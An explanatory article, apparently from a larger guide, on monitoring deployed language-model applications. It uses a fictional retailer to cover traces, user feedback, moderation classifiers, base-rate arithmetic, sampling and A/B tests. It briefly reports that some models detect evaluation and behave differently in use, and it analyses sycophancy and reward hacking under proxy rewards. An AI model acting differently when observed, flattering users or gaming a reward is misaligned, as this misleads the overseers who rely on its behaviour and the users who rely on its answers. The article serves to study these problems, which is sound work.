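# How deployed language model applications are monitored: human feedback, content moderation and compliance checks

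## What is monitored after release, and by whom

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to text. Most people use one through an application, such as a customer-service assistant, a general chatbot or a tool that drafts doctors' notes, which combines the model with instructions, document search, tools and filters. The organisation that makes the model is the provider, and the one that puts it to use is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly as any tracking, evaluation or data collection once a system is in at least partial working use.

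Developers also test applications before release, but Rao and colleagues explain why this is not enough. Testers work in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and real users bring situations that the tests did not cover. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how well any particular kind of monitoring works.

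### The parts of an application

Brackwell, a fictional online retailer of household goods, runs an assistant that handles about 10,000 customer conversations a day. A customer types a question about returning a kettle and sees an answer a few seconds later. In between, the question may pass through several calls to a language model. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives a typical sequence for a business application: a safety check, a guess at what the user wants, a rewrite of the question for the search engine, an answer based on the documents found, and a final formatting step.

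| Part | What it does at Brackwell | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the answers and chooses which tool to use | The provider trains, updates and retires it; Brackwell chooses which one to call |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions on tone, limits and when to hand over to a person | Brackwell |
| Document search | Finds passages in policies, help pages and manuals and adds them to the model's input | Brackwell's developers run the search; other departments write the documents |
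| Tools | Look up an order or start a refund | Brackwell, and any outside firm whose system a tool connects to |
| Filters | Score messages for prohibited content and block or redirect some of them | The provider runs its own, and Brackwell can add more |

Customers also take part in monitoring. In its guidance on shared responsibility, Microsoft treats usage as a separate layer alongside the platform and the application, because what users type strongly influences the output.

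With control spread this widely, each party can blame another when something goes wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, tries to prevent this by assigning accountability in advance. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) proposes that each component should have exactly one accountable party. One example is a customer chatbot that an attacker has tricked into revealing personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such tricks and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer had to classify the data, decide what the chatbot could access and have a plan for incidents. Responsibilities are less settled in practice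 than in this proposal. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were still asking who should monitor and who should fix the problems found.

### Why behaviour changes when the code does not

Brackwell's code refers to its model by name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common weaknesses in software built on language models, distinguishes two kinds of name. The provider can point a moving alias, such as "gpt-4o", at a newer version, while a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", stays fixed. An application that uses the alias can therefore behave differently without any change to its source code. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias "chat-latest" moved three times in 2026, on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Repairs also change behaviour. On 25 September OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its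 GPT-6 models processed images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

Using a snapshot postpones a change of model. OpenAI will shut down the snapshot just mentioned on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months.

A model that keeps its name may still change its behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months with 248,400 calls. A year later, the providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the test. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its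 former size. Facchini calls a change behind an unchanged model name "version drift" and the replacement or removal of a model "product drift". Because only one model survived, the test shows that version drift happens but not how often. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a deployer would notice lower accuracy, refusals of requests that used to work, or output in a format that other software can no longer read.

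Documents change too. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer-service assistant whose makers had to cope with continual changes in product policies, help articles and customers' questions. Customers also change. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, lists new user behaviour and seasonal effects among the causes of decline. In January, people who want to return presents without a receipt contact Brackwell's assistant. If teenagers or confused elderly customers begin to use it, the same answers may carry different risks. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that who the users are "changes the stakes". Engineers use the word drift for any change over time in inputs, model behaviour or quality standards that makes earlier measurements unreliable.

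### The trace

To notice any of this, Brackwell has to store a record of what its assistant did in each interaction, called a trace. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still under development, sets out what a trace can hold under OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording the behaviour of software. A trace can include the model that the application requested and the model that answered, the conversation's identifier, the system prompt and the messages in order. It can also include the search query, the documents found with a relevance score for each, and every tool call with its inputs and result. Adding the version of the system prompt and the filters' scores makes a trace more useful. Since June 2026, OpenAI has offered moderation scores for the question and the answer in the same response as the answer, which makes them easy to store together. For agents, which are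 applications that carry out long tasks with little supervision, CoSAI also wants a record of attempts to cross a set boundary and of every time a person overrode the system.

Separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered show which version a moving alias points to, as when a request names "gpt-4" and the reply comes from "gpt-4-0613". They don't reveal version drift, where the model changes but the name in both fields stays the same.

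By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the instructions, messages and answers because they take up space and often contain personal data. A team that keeps the default can see how long a request took and which model replied, but it cannot read the answer a customer is complaining about. For live systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the text elsewhere, under its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the trace. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations have a reliable way to assess the quality of live output beyond error rates and response times.

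### One bad answer, from complaint to repair

On 1 October, Brackwell cuts its return period for kitchen appliances from 60 days to 30. The web team publishes a new policy page, but the old page stays in the document index. Two weeks later, a customer asks whether she can still return a kettle she bought six weeks ago. The search finds both pages, the model relies on the old one, and the assistant tells her she can.

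The trace records her question, both pages with their scores, the answer, and filter scores close to zero, but nobody looks at it. After the returns desk turns her down, she goes back to the chat, presses the thumbs-down button and writes an angry comment. This is explicit feedback, a judgement that a user gives on purpose. If she had only rephrased her question or left, Brackwell would have had only implicit feedback, a judgement inferred from behaviour. Brackwell might also have found the error without her if an automated grader, a language model with written criteria, had scored a sample of each day's answers.

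A support manager sorts the complaints by seriousness, treating a false promise about money as urgent and leaving a clumsy greeting for later. A search of the traces for the old page finds 140 more conversations that relied on it. If the customer had threatened to harm herself, the manager would have passed the case to a specialist team at once. Handing a flagged case to a reviewer, a specialist team or an outside authority is called escalation.

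Next, a reviewer reads the trace to find out which part failed, which can save a lot of effort. Wu and colleagues examined 309 past customer questions and found that their search placed the right help article among its first 50 candidates 97% of the time, but ranked it first only 56% of the time. Switching to a different language model changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point. The weak part was the ranking, so they retrained the ranking model, and the share of sessions handled correctly rose from 86.5% to 88.5% in a separate test of 200 sessions. The diagnosis looks sound, but the difference is four sessions, too few to estimate the size of the gain.

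At Brackwell the problem is in the documents, and deleting the old page fixes it. Other faults need a new instruction in the system prompt, a corrected tool or further training. At Airbnb, support staff supply the corrections as they work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 40 employees, over more than 5,000 cases, compared pairs of suggested replies, marked whether the documents behind them were relevant and flagged missing ones. The time to update the models fell from three months to weeks. The share of relevant documents among the search's first 75 results rose from 63% to 71%. Retraining on labels from the older offline process had already raised it to 67%, so only about half of the gain is due to the new method.

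Before releasing the repair, Brackwell adds the kettle question to its regression set, a fixed collection of test cases, many from past failures, that it reruns before each change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language model systems safely, recommends this for every update to models, document indexes, tools or policies. It also defines a measure of change as the share of test requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome, such as answering where the old version handed over to a person. A high share may reflect an improvement rather than harm, but the team can use the measure to find which requests to inspect. It would miss the kettle case, because the assistant gives an answer both before and after the repair and only the content differs, so somebody still has to check that the answer is right. A new model should be tested as new code is, and *AI Assurance*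 recommends that the team recheck every step that uses the model, since a newer one may interpret the same system prompt differently.

Brackwell then releases the change to some of its customers. It can run an A/B test by randomly assigning customers to the old and new versions and comparing the results. Afterwards, the team monitors complaints about returns and checks for new problems elsewhere. SE-ML advises setting up automatic rollback to the previous model in case a retrained one does worse.

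### Feedback, moderation and compliance

The kettle answer was a quality failure, and it was caught through user feedback, which measures whether an answer was good. Moderation checks whether content is allowed, and a polite but false statement about returns breaks no content rule. Feedback also misses some content that does break the rules, since a customer who gets help forging a receipt may well press thumbs-up.

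Compliance checks assess whether the organisation can show that it met its legal and contractual duties. Suppose that in the spring a consumer authority asks Brackwell when it learned of the false promises and what it did about them. Ratings would be of little help in answering. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank's assistant for mortgage questions goes wrong and the compliance staff open a review. They need to know whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope, whether anyone made emergency fixes and who authorised them. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) separates monitoring, which runs continuously while a system operates, from auditing, which examines past behaviour against set requirements. Compliance work involves a lot of auditing, and auditors can examine only what was recorded at the time.

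Rao and colleagues divide the field more finely, into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Functionality and human factors belong largely to feedback, and the part of security that concerns misuse belongs to moderation. Operations, such as server uptime, and large-scale impacts on society fall mostly outside all three streams.

The streams draw on the same traces, and in a small firm the same few people may read them. Large providers deliberately mix staff from different specialties. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a single team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team combines automated checks on live conversations with human review, and its responses range from adding system prompt instructions to closing accounts. It also works with the staff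 who train the models. Those staff may adjust the reward signal, the score used in training to make some responses more likely than others. Findings from moderation can therefore change the model by the same route as users' ratings.

A deployer sees only part of this monitoring. Since June 2026 OpenAI has given its business customers a dashboard of the requests it blocked, sorted by end user if the customer sends an identifier. Since September it has also checked agent work by its GPT-6 Astra model, and these checks can stop a conversation for review. Brackwell's customers could therefore run into a block that Brackwell did not set.

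Sharing traces creates conflict because quality reviewers want to keep full conversations for a long time, while privacy rules encourage keeping less. CoSAI points out that an agent's session history may count as a record under data regulations, so someone has to decide how long to keep it.

### The measurement terms

Suppose Brackwell installs a moderation classifier to look for threats against its delivery drivers. A moderation classifier is a model that scores each message or conversation for prohibited or risky content. The base rate is the share of conversations that contain such a threat, whether or not anyone notices. The threshold is the score above which the system takes an action, such as sending the conversation to a reviewer.

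Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really contain a threat. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. People easily confuse the two, but a classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. When threats are rare, it can leave nearly all ordinary customers alone even though most of the conversations it flags for reviewers are harmless.

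Recall is the share of real threats that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold usually catches more threats but also raises more false alarms. Of these figures, recall is the hardest to measure in live service, because the missed threats are among the thousands of conversations that nobody reviewed. Brackwell will find them only if it also reads a sample of those conversations.

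## What arithmetic and statistics imply for monitoring

In an invented example, Brackwell's classifier for threats against delivery drivers catches 90% of real threats in testing and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations. Even with these results, whether its flags are worth reviewing depends on how common threats are.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If one conversation in a thousand contains a threat, then 1,000 of the million conversations the assistant handles in 100 days contain one. The classifier flags 900 of those. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Reviewers therefore receive 10,890 conversations, of which about 8% contain a threat.

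Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The numerator is the share of all conversations that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly. When violations are rare, 1 − π is close to 1 and the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. Perfect recall would raise Brackwell's precision only from 8% to 9%, while a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

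*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security. It considers a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector catches all of these, two thirds of its alarms will be real only if it wrongly flags no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson expected security staff to ignore a system if half its alarms were false, but the evidence came from power stations and factories because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

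Applying the same formula can reverse a choice between two products. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the combination 13%, because the combination's false-positive rate is about nine times as high.

Rearranging the formula shows that the odds that a flag is right equal the odds of a violation before any check, multiplied by R/F. For half of all flags to be right when one conversation in a thousand contains a threat, a classifier needs an R/F of 999, and Brackwell's is 90. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this to predictions of violent reoffending and points out that the limit holds for human judgement as well as for any kind of software.

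### Adding a second check

Brackwell could have a language model reread every flagged conversation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this second check confirms 95% of the real threats it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless conversations. It would then confirm 855 threats and about 500 harmless conversations. Precision would rise from 8% to about 63%, and reviewers would read about 1,350 conversations instead of 10,890. However, the classifier had already missed 100 threats and the second check would miss another 45, so overall recall would fall from 90% to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95).

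This calculation is safe if Brackwell measured the second check on conversations that the classifier had flagged. If it measured each check separately on general test data, it has to assume that the two checks err independently. The second check must be no more likely to flag harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flagged than other harmless ones, and no more likely to miss threats that the classifier missed than other threats.

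Recall hardly depends on the assumption that the two checks err independently. If one check misses 10% of threats and the other 5%, together they miss between 10% and 15%, however much their errors overlap. Precision depends on the assumption much more. A customer's joke about murdering the driver over a late parcel may well mislead both checks. If the second check wrongly confirmed 30% of the classifier's false alarms instead of 5%, precision would fall to about 22%.

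Independence between checks is also the assumption most likely to fail. *Agentic Security* (2026), which does the same calculation for software that searches for security holes, says the assumption is "routinely violated" when both checks use models from one family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

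Two later experiments measured how much judges' errors can overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a cheap classifier-like model, with three language models on 5,003 judgements about the quality of texts. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

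Neither experiment involved moderation, so the overlap there could be larger or smaller. *Agentic Security* recommends a second check that uses another provider's model, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. Kohli's result suggests that changing the provider will not be enough. Brackwell should test the second check on a sample of the classifier's flags.

It also has to guess the base rate, and the guess makes a large difference. With the same invented error rates, a million conversations give these results:

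| Base rate | Real threats | Precision of the classifier | Precision after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 48% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.9% | 15% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also warns that a false-positive rate measured on deliberately difficult test cases may be higher than the rate on ordinary traffic. For a single classifier, the assumption most likely to fail is that its error rates stay the same wherever it runs. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) found that they changed in a working dataset whose entries a detector had selected.

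### What votes measure

Users' votes mislead for a similar reason. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of the assistant's answers are bad, that 10% of customers with a bad answer press thumbs-down, and that 1% of customers with a good answer press thumbs-up. Of 10,000 conversations in a day, 500 include a bad answer and produce 50 negative votes, while the other 9,500 produce 95 positive ones. About 34% of the votes are negative, nearly seven times the true share of bad answers.

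Brackwell then makes the buttons easier to find, and satisfied customers vote twice as often. The negative share falls to about 21%, although the answers are as good as before. The new buttons could also hide a real decline. If bad answers doubled to 10% at the same time, 36% of votes would be negative, almost the same share as before the change.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows that more votes do not solve the problem. A company can count positive and negative votes, but those two numbers depend on three unknowns: the share of good answers, the voting rate of satisfied users and the voting rate of dissatisfied users. Brackwell's 50 negative and 95 positive votes would fit equally well if 20% of answers were bad and 2.5% of dissatisfied customers and 1.2% of satisfied customers voted.

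Morandi and Viswanathan tested how large the error can become by simulating which users would vote on a public collection of model answers, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The raw share of positive votes was wrong by 2.5 percentage points when satisfaction had no effect on voting, and by 43 points when dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely to vote. A correction that assumed typical voting rates kept the error between 4 and 13 points throughout. But when satisfaction had no effect on voting, the correction raised the error from 2.5 points to 12.5.

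They also cite a working application where 34% of feedback was positive and the corrected estimate of quality was 83%, a figure from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote.

Anyone who follows a chart of votes over time assumes that voting habits stay the same. This assumption fails most easily, because a new button, a pop-up request or a different mix of customers can change those habits. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that a feedback button attracts satisfied and dissatisfied users more than neutral ones, while a direct request prompts some people to respond and annoys others. It therefore advises caution when comparing ratings from different channels.

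Drug regulators face the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance tells companies not to use such reports to work out how common a side effect is. The reports can still reveal that a problem exists, as the kettle complaint did for Brackwell. To find out how common it is, someone has to judge conversations chosen regardless of whether the users voted.

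### When reviewers find nothing wrong

In another invented example, a reviewer at Brackwell reads 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no false promise about money. If a share p of all conversations contained one, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% for p = 1%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, which still allows nearly 100 false promises a day.

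If a sample of n conversations contains no cases of a problem, the exact 95% upper limit on the problem's rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials. This limit is close to 3/n when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this "rule of three" because some were reporting operations with no complications. A team that wants to rule out a rate of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 conversations without a single case.

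*SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a collection meet a description. If its sample contains no match, the service gives an estimate of zero with an upper limit of at least 1%, because a range from zero to zero would imply too much certainty.

The rule requires a random sample of live conversations, but teams often have a set of test prompts instead. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that no harmful answers to 520 test prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, but only for prompts of that kind. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. If real users ask different things, a test with no harmful answers gives no upper bound on the rate in live use. The test prompts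 may still resemble real attacks, but the comparison did not cover those.

Even a sample of live traffic may contain less information than its size suggests. If Brackwell's 300 conversations came from 30 customers with ten each, and conversations with the same customer tended to go wrong together, they might be worth only about 160 independent ones. This figure comes from the standard correction Kaur describes, assuming a modest correlation of 0.1, and would raise the upper limit to roughly 1.9%. The limit would also double if the reviewer recognised only half of all false promises. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations, adds that the team must fix the sample size in advance and start counting again when the mix of tasks changes.

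### Reading more of the risky conversations

Reading a random sample wastes effort when failures are rare, so Brackwell might prefer to read more of the conversations its automated grader has flagged. It can still estimate the overall failure rate as long as it knows each conversation's chance of selection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the grader flags 200 of a day's 10,000 conversations as possible false promises. Reviewers read half of the flagged ones and one in 50 of the rest:

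| Group | Conversations | Read | False promises found | Each one counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 196 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The reviewers found 42 false promises in 296 conversations, or 14%, but that figure mostly reflects which conversations they chose to read. Multiplying each false promise they found by the number of conversations it represents gives 180 in 10,000, or 1.8%. From the table, the grader's estimated recall is 44%, since it flagged 80 of about 180 false promises.

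The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on two conversations. One more false promise found among the unflagged conversations would add 50 to the total. Even if the reviewers had found none there, by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 150 missed false promises, so Brackwell could not conclude that the grader catches everything.

Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate how often its users see prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gives widely viewed and risky-looking posts a higher chance of selection, then divides by that chance when it calculates the total. For the same number of labels, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one based on views alone. Favouring risky posts too strongly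 makes the estimate less precise, because a few rarely selected posts then carry very large weights. In a simulation, the most extreme setting made the margin of error nearly three times as wide as the moderate one.

Weighting corrects for how conversations were chosen but not for labelling errors, and accurate labelling is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that the true violation rate is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts. By the precision formula, about half of the apparent violations are then false. If the team knows the labeller's recall r and false-positive rate f, it can correct the measured rate m to (m − f)/(r − f). Dobi and colleagues report that daily swings in many of Pinterest's figures came more from labelling quality and changes in topic than from chance, so a larger sample would not remove them.

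### How many conversations a comparison needs

Before Brackwell releases a new system prompt to everyone, it wants to know whether the prompt makes answers worse. It runs an A/B test and counts bad answers in each group, or arm. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a chosen size (the power). For a change from rate p₁ to p₂, each arm then needs about this many conversations:

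n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 follows from the chosen significance level and power. In an invented test, detecting a rise in bad answers from 5% to 6% takes about 8,150 conversations per arm. With 5,000 conversations a day in each arm, Brackwell has enough in less than two days. Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% in a rarer failure, such as a false promise of a refund, takes about 431,000 conversations per arm, or 86 days. Both rates rise by a fifth, but the second test needs far more conversations because the absolute difference is much smaller, and halving that difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

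Many pre-release tests are too small for such comparisons. Kaur calculates that showing a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. The eight test suites in that study contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, so their chance of detecting the fall is between 15% and 59%. Large platforms can detect much smaller relative changes in live data. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day and can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% by comparing whole weeks.

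The formula assumes that Brackwell looks at the result once, after collecting the planned number of conversations. This assumption fails most often with a live dashboard, because people check every morning and stop when the difference looks significant. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and ten evenly spaced checks of a growing sample raise the risk of at least one from 5% to about 19%. Watching many measures has a similar effect. With 20 unrelated charts and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%.

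*Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced a type of significance test for A/B experiments that remains valid whenever the user decides to stop. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method in a commercial Adobe product. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and tested the result after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while anytime-valid tests kept the rate below 5%. Anytime-valid tests have a wider margin of error at any given sample size, so a team that can wait until the end to test its results is better off with an ordinary test.

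Neither method corrects for a poor measure. If Brackwell compared the share of thumbs-down votes instead of reviewed answers, a friendlier prompt that encouraged satisfied customers to vote could lower that share and look like an improvement in quality.

### Adding users' approval to the reward

Votes can do more damage once they are used in training. Suppose Brackwell trains its own model and gives each answer a primary score for accuracy and helpfulness, then adds a second reward signal that predicts users' approval. The two weights add up to one, so any weight given to approval reduces the weight on the primary score by the same amount.

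A customer asks whether his plan to repair a kettle's wiring is a good one. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the totals are:

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

They are equal at w = 0.375. Once approval has more than 37.5% of the weight, training favours the flattering answer, even though the candid one still scores higher on the primary signal. A team that averages the two scores gives approval 50%, which is above that threshold. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after it had added a reward based on users' votes.

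The calculation treats the scores as fixed, but training changes which answers the model produces. The assumption most likely to fail is that the score will track quality in the new answers as it did in ordinary ones. Such a failure is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers call the score a proxy because it stands in for the quality they want.

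*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. A model has three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

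The reward scores C highest even though C is the worst answer, so strong training makes C the model's usual answer. A team that tested the reward only on the model's ordinary answers before training would probably miss this, because C is rare at that stage and the reward correctly ranks A above B.

Experiments with trained models show a similar divergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained models harder and harder against a proxy for human preferences. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Their "true" score came from another model standing in for people, so the experiment doesn't establish how soon the pattern would appear with real users.

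In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was rewarded for surface features of its answers. Its proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, but its true score stayed near zero, so the model neither improved nor got worse.

Not every imperfect reward leads to this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the outcome depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. Training on the proxy remains useful if very large errors are rarer than very good answers. If such errors are more common, the highest scores increasingly go to answers whose scores are far too high, and further training becomes useless or harmful. A company seldom knows in advance which case applies, but it can find out by having people judge a random sample of answers during training and keeping those judgements out of the reward.

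## What interface studies and conversation logs show about user feedback

The calculations so far have treated a vote as a clear yes or no. In practice, a customer has to notice a button, understand what it is for and decide it is worth pressing. Brackwell then has to turn the click into a record that somebody can act on.

### The forms that feedback takes

The most common form of explicit feedback is a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons next to an answer. Some tools, such as the plugin in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), also let users rate the whole conversation. Developers can use ratings of single answers to find where a conversation went wrong, and the overall rating to tell whether the user got what they wanted.

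After a user votes on an answer, many applications offer preset reasons, such as "inaccurate", and a box for comments. Users can often report content they consider harmful or illegal separately, through a menu. Some applications also show two answers side by side and let the user choose the better one, though this choice doesn't show whether either answer was good. ChatGPT had added this kind of comparison by May 2024, according to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024).

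In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Of these, 76% had ever voted on an answer, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and only 29% had written a comment. Those who commented mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or improve the product, and social or ethical concerns were the least common motive. The researchers looked for people who had given feedback, so the survey does not measure how often ordinary users vote. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 41% already had experience with AI or data science tools.

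Implicit feedback comes from what users do after a response. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they did when a chatbot went wrong. Eight said they often repeated or rephrased the request. Others started a new conversation or switched to a different chatbot, and six sometimes accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves.

A user who copies a poor answer into a document and corrects it there leaves the same trace as a satisfied user. Brackwell can learn from edits only when users make them inside its own application, as when a support employee changes a suggested reply before sending it. An abandoned conversation is just as ambiguous, since people also leave when they have what they need.

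More tracking might help, but it would reduce users' privacy. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers, with their consent, over 1,336 question-and-answer interactions. The study was partly motivated by earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied.

### The eBay study of feedback tools

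In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined feedback tools in a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay. They first inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on those features. These included ten dedicated AI tools, such as ChatGPT, and six eBay features. Nearly all asked for negative feedback, but some did not ask for positive feedback or asked for it in less detail.

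Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, and legal and privacy specialists, each rated three of 12 products on 11 criteria, such as how easily a user could find the feedback button. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a prototype. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined a problem with it, such as a biased or inaccurate response, and showed the researchers how they would report it.

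Participants readily chose the thumbs buttons for an unhelpful answer. For a potentially harmful answer or a technical fault, some skipped them, especially if they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. They looked in menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support, and some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. Putting a flag next to the thumbs didn't solve this, because some people could not tell how it differed from thumbs-down. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs for every kind of problem and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu. If Brackwell's quality team read only the comments submitted through the thumbs, it could miss some of the most serious complaints.

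Most participants liked preset reasons, partly because they thought a sorted complaint was more likely to reach the right person. They thought eight was a reasonable number of options, and several wanted "Other" at the end. But most were unsure whether they could choose more than one reason, or wrongly assumed that they could not. A count of reasons may therefore include only the problem that each user thought most important. The employees also found it hard to separate "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".

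All the lists of preset reasons covered quality problems such as accuracy and tone, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. A few products placed these harm-related reasons one menu level down or in a separate reporting process. If a form omits these reasons or makes them hard to find, a company could receive no complaints about bias because users had no obvious place to report it.

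Adding the missing categories was difficult. Some participants didn't see how "Stereotyping or bias" could apply to eBay, and those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Participants associated "Unsafe" mainly with physical danger, not harassment. The researchers therefore suggest two broader options, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful", and advise companies to keep them even if few people use them. Broader options are easier for users, but a reviewer must read the complaints to count cases of bias.

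Most of the products did not explain what data would accompany a vote or who would see it. If there was a notice, it usually appeared only after the click, and by then some applications had already sent the vote. Many participants expected eBay to receive the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it. Only two thought of other data, such as their location or purchase history.

The study is good at finding ways a form can confuse people, but 13 participants are too few to show how common each problem is. All were US-based eBay users aged 36 to 70, and they responded to imagined problems while a researcher watched. The inspected products were popular, free and available in English, and all the raters worked for eBay. eBay funded two of the four authors and employed the other two. It also reviewed the manuscript and made edits to protect confidential information, although the outside researchers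 ran and analysed the user tests.

Frik and colleagues did not measure whether their design brings in more or better feedback. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people do tasks in both ChatGPT and a version with six added aids for giving feedback. The aids led to more frequent and higher-quality feedback, but the tasks were assigned and the participants knew that researchers were studying them.

### From a click to a usable record

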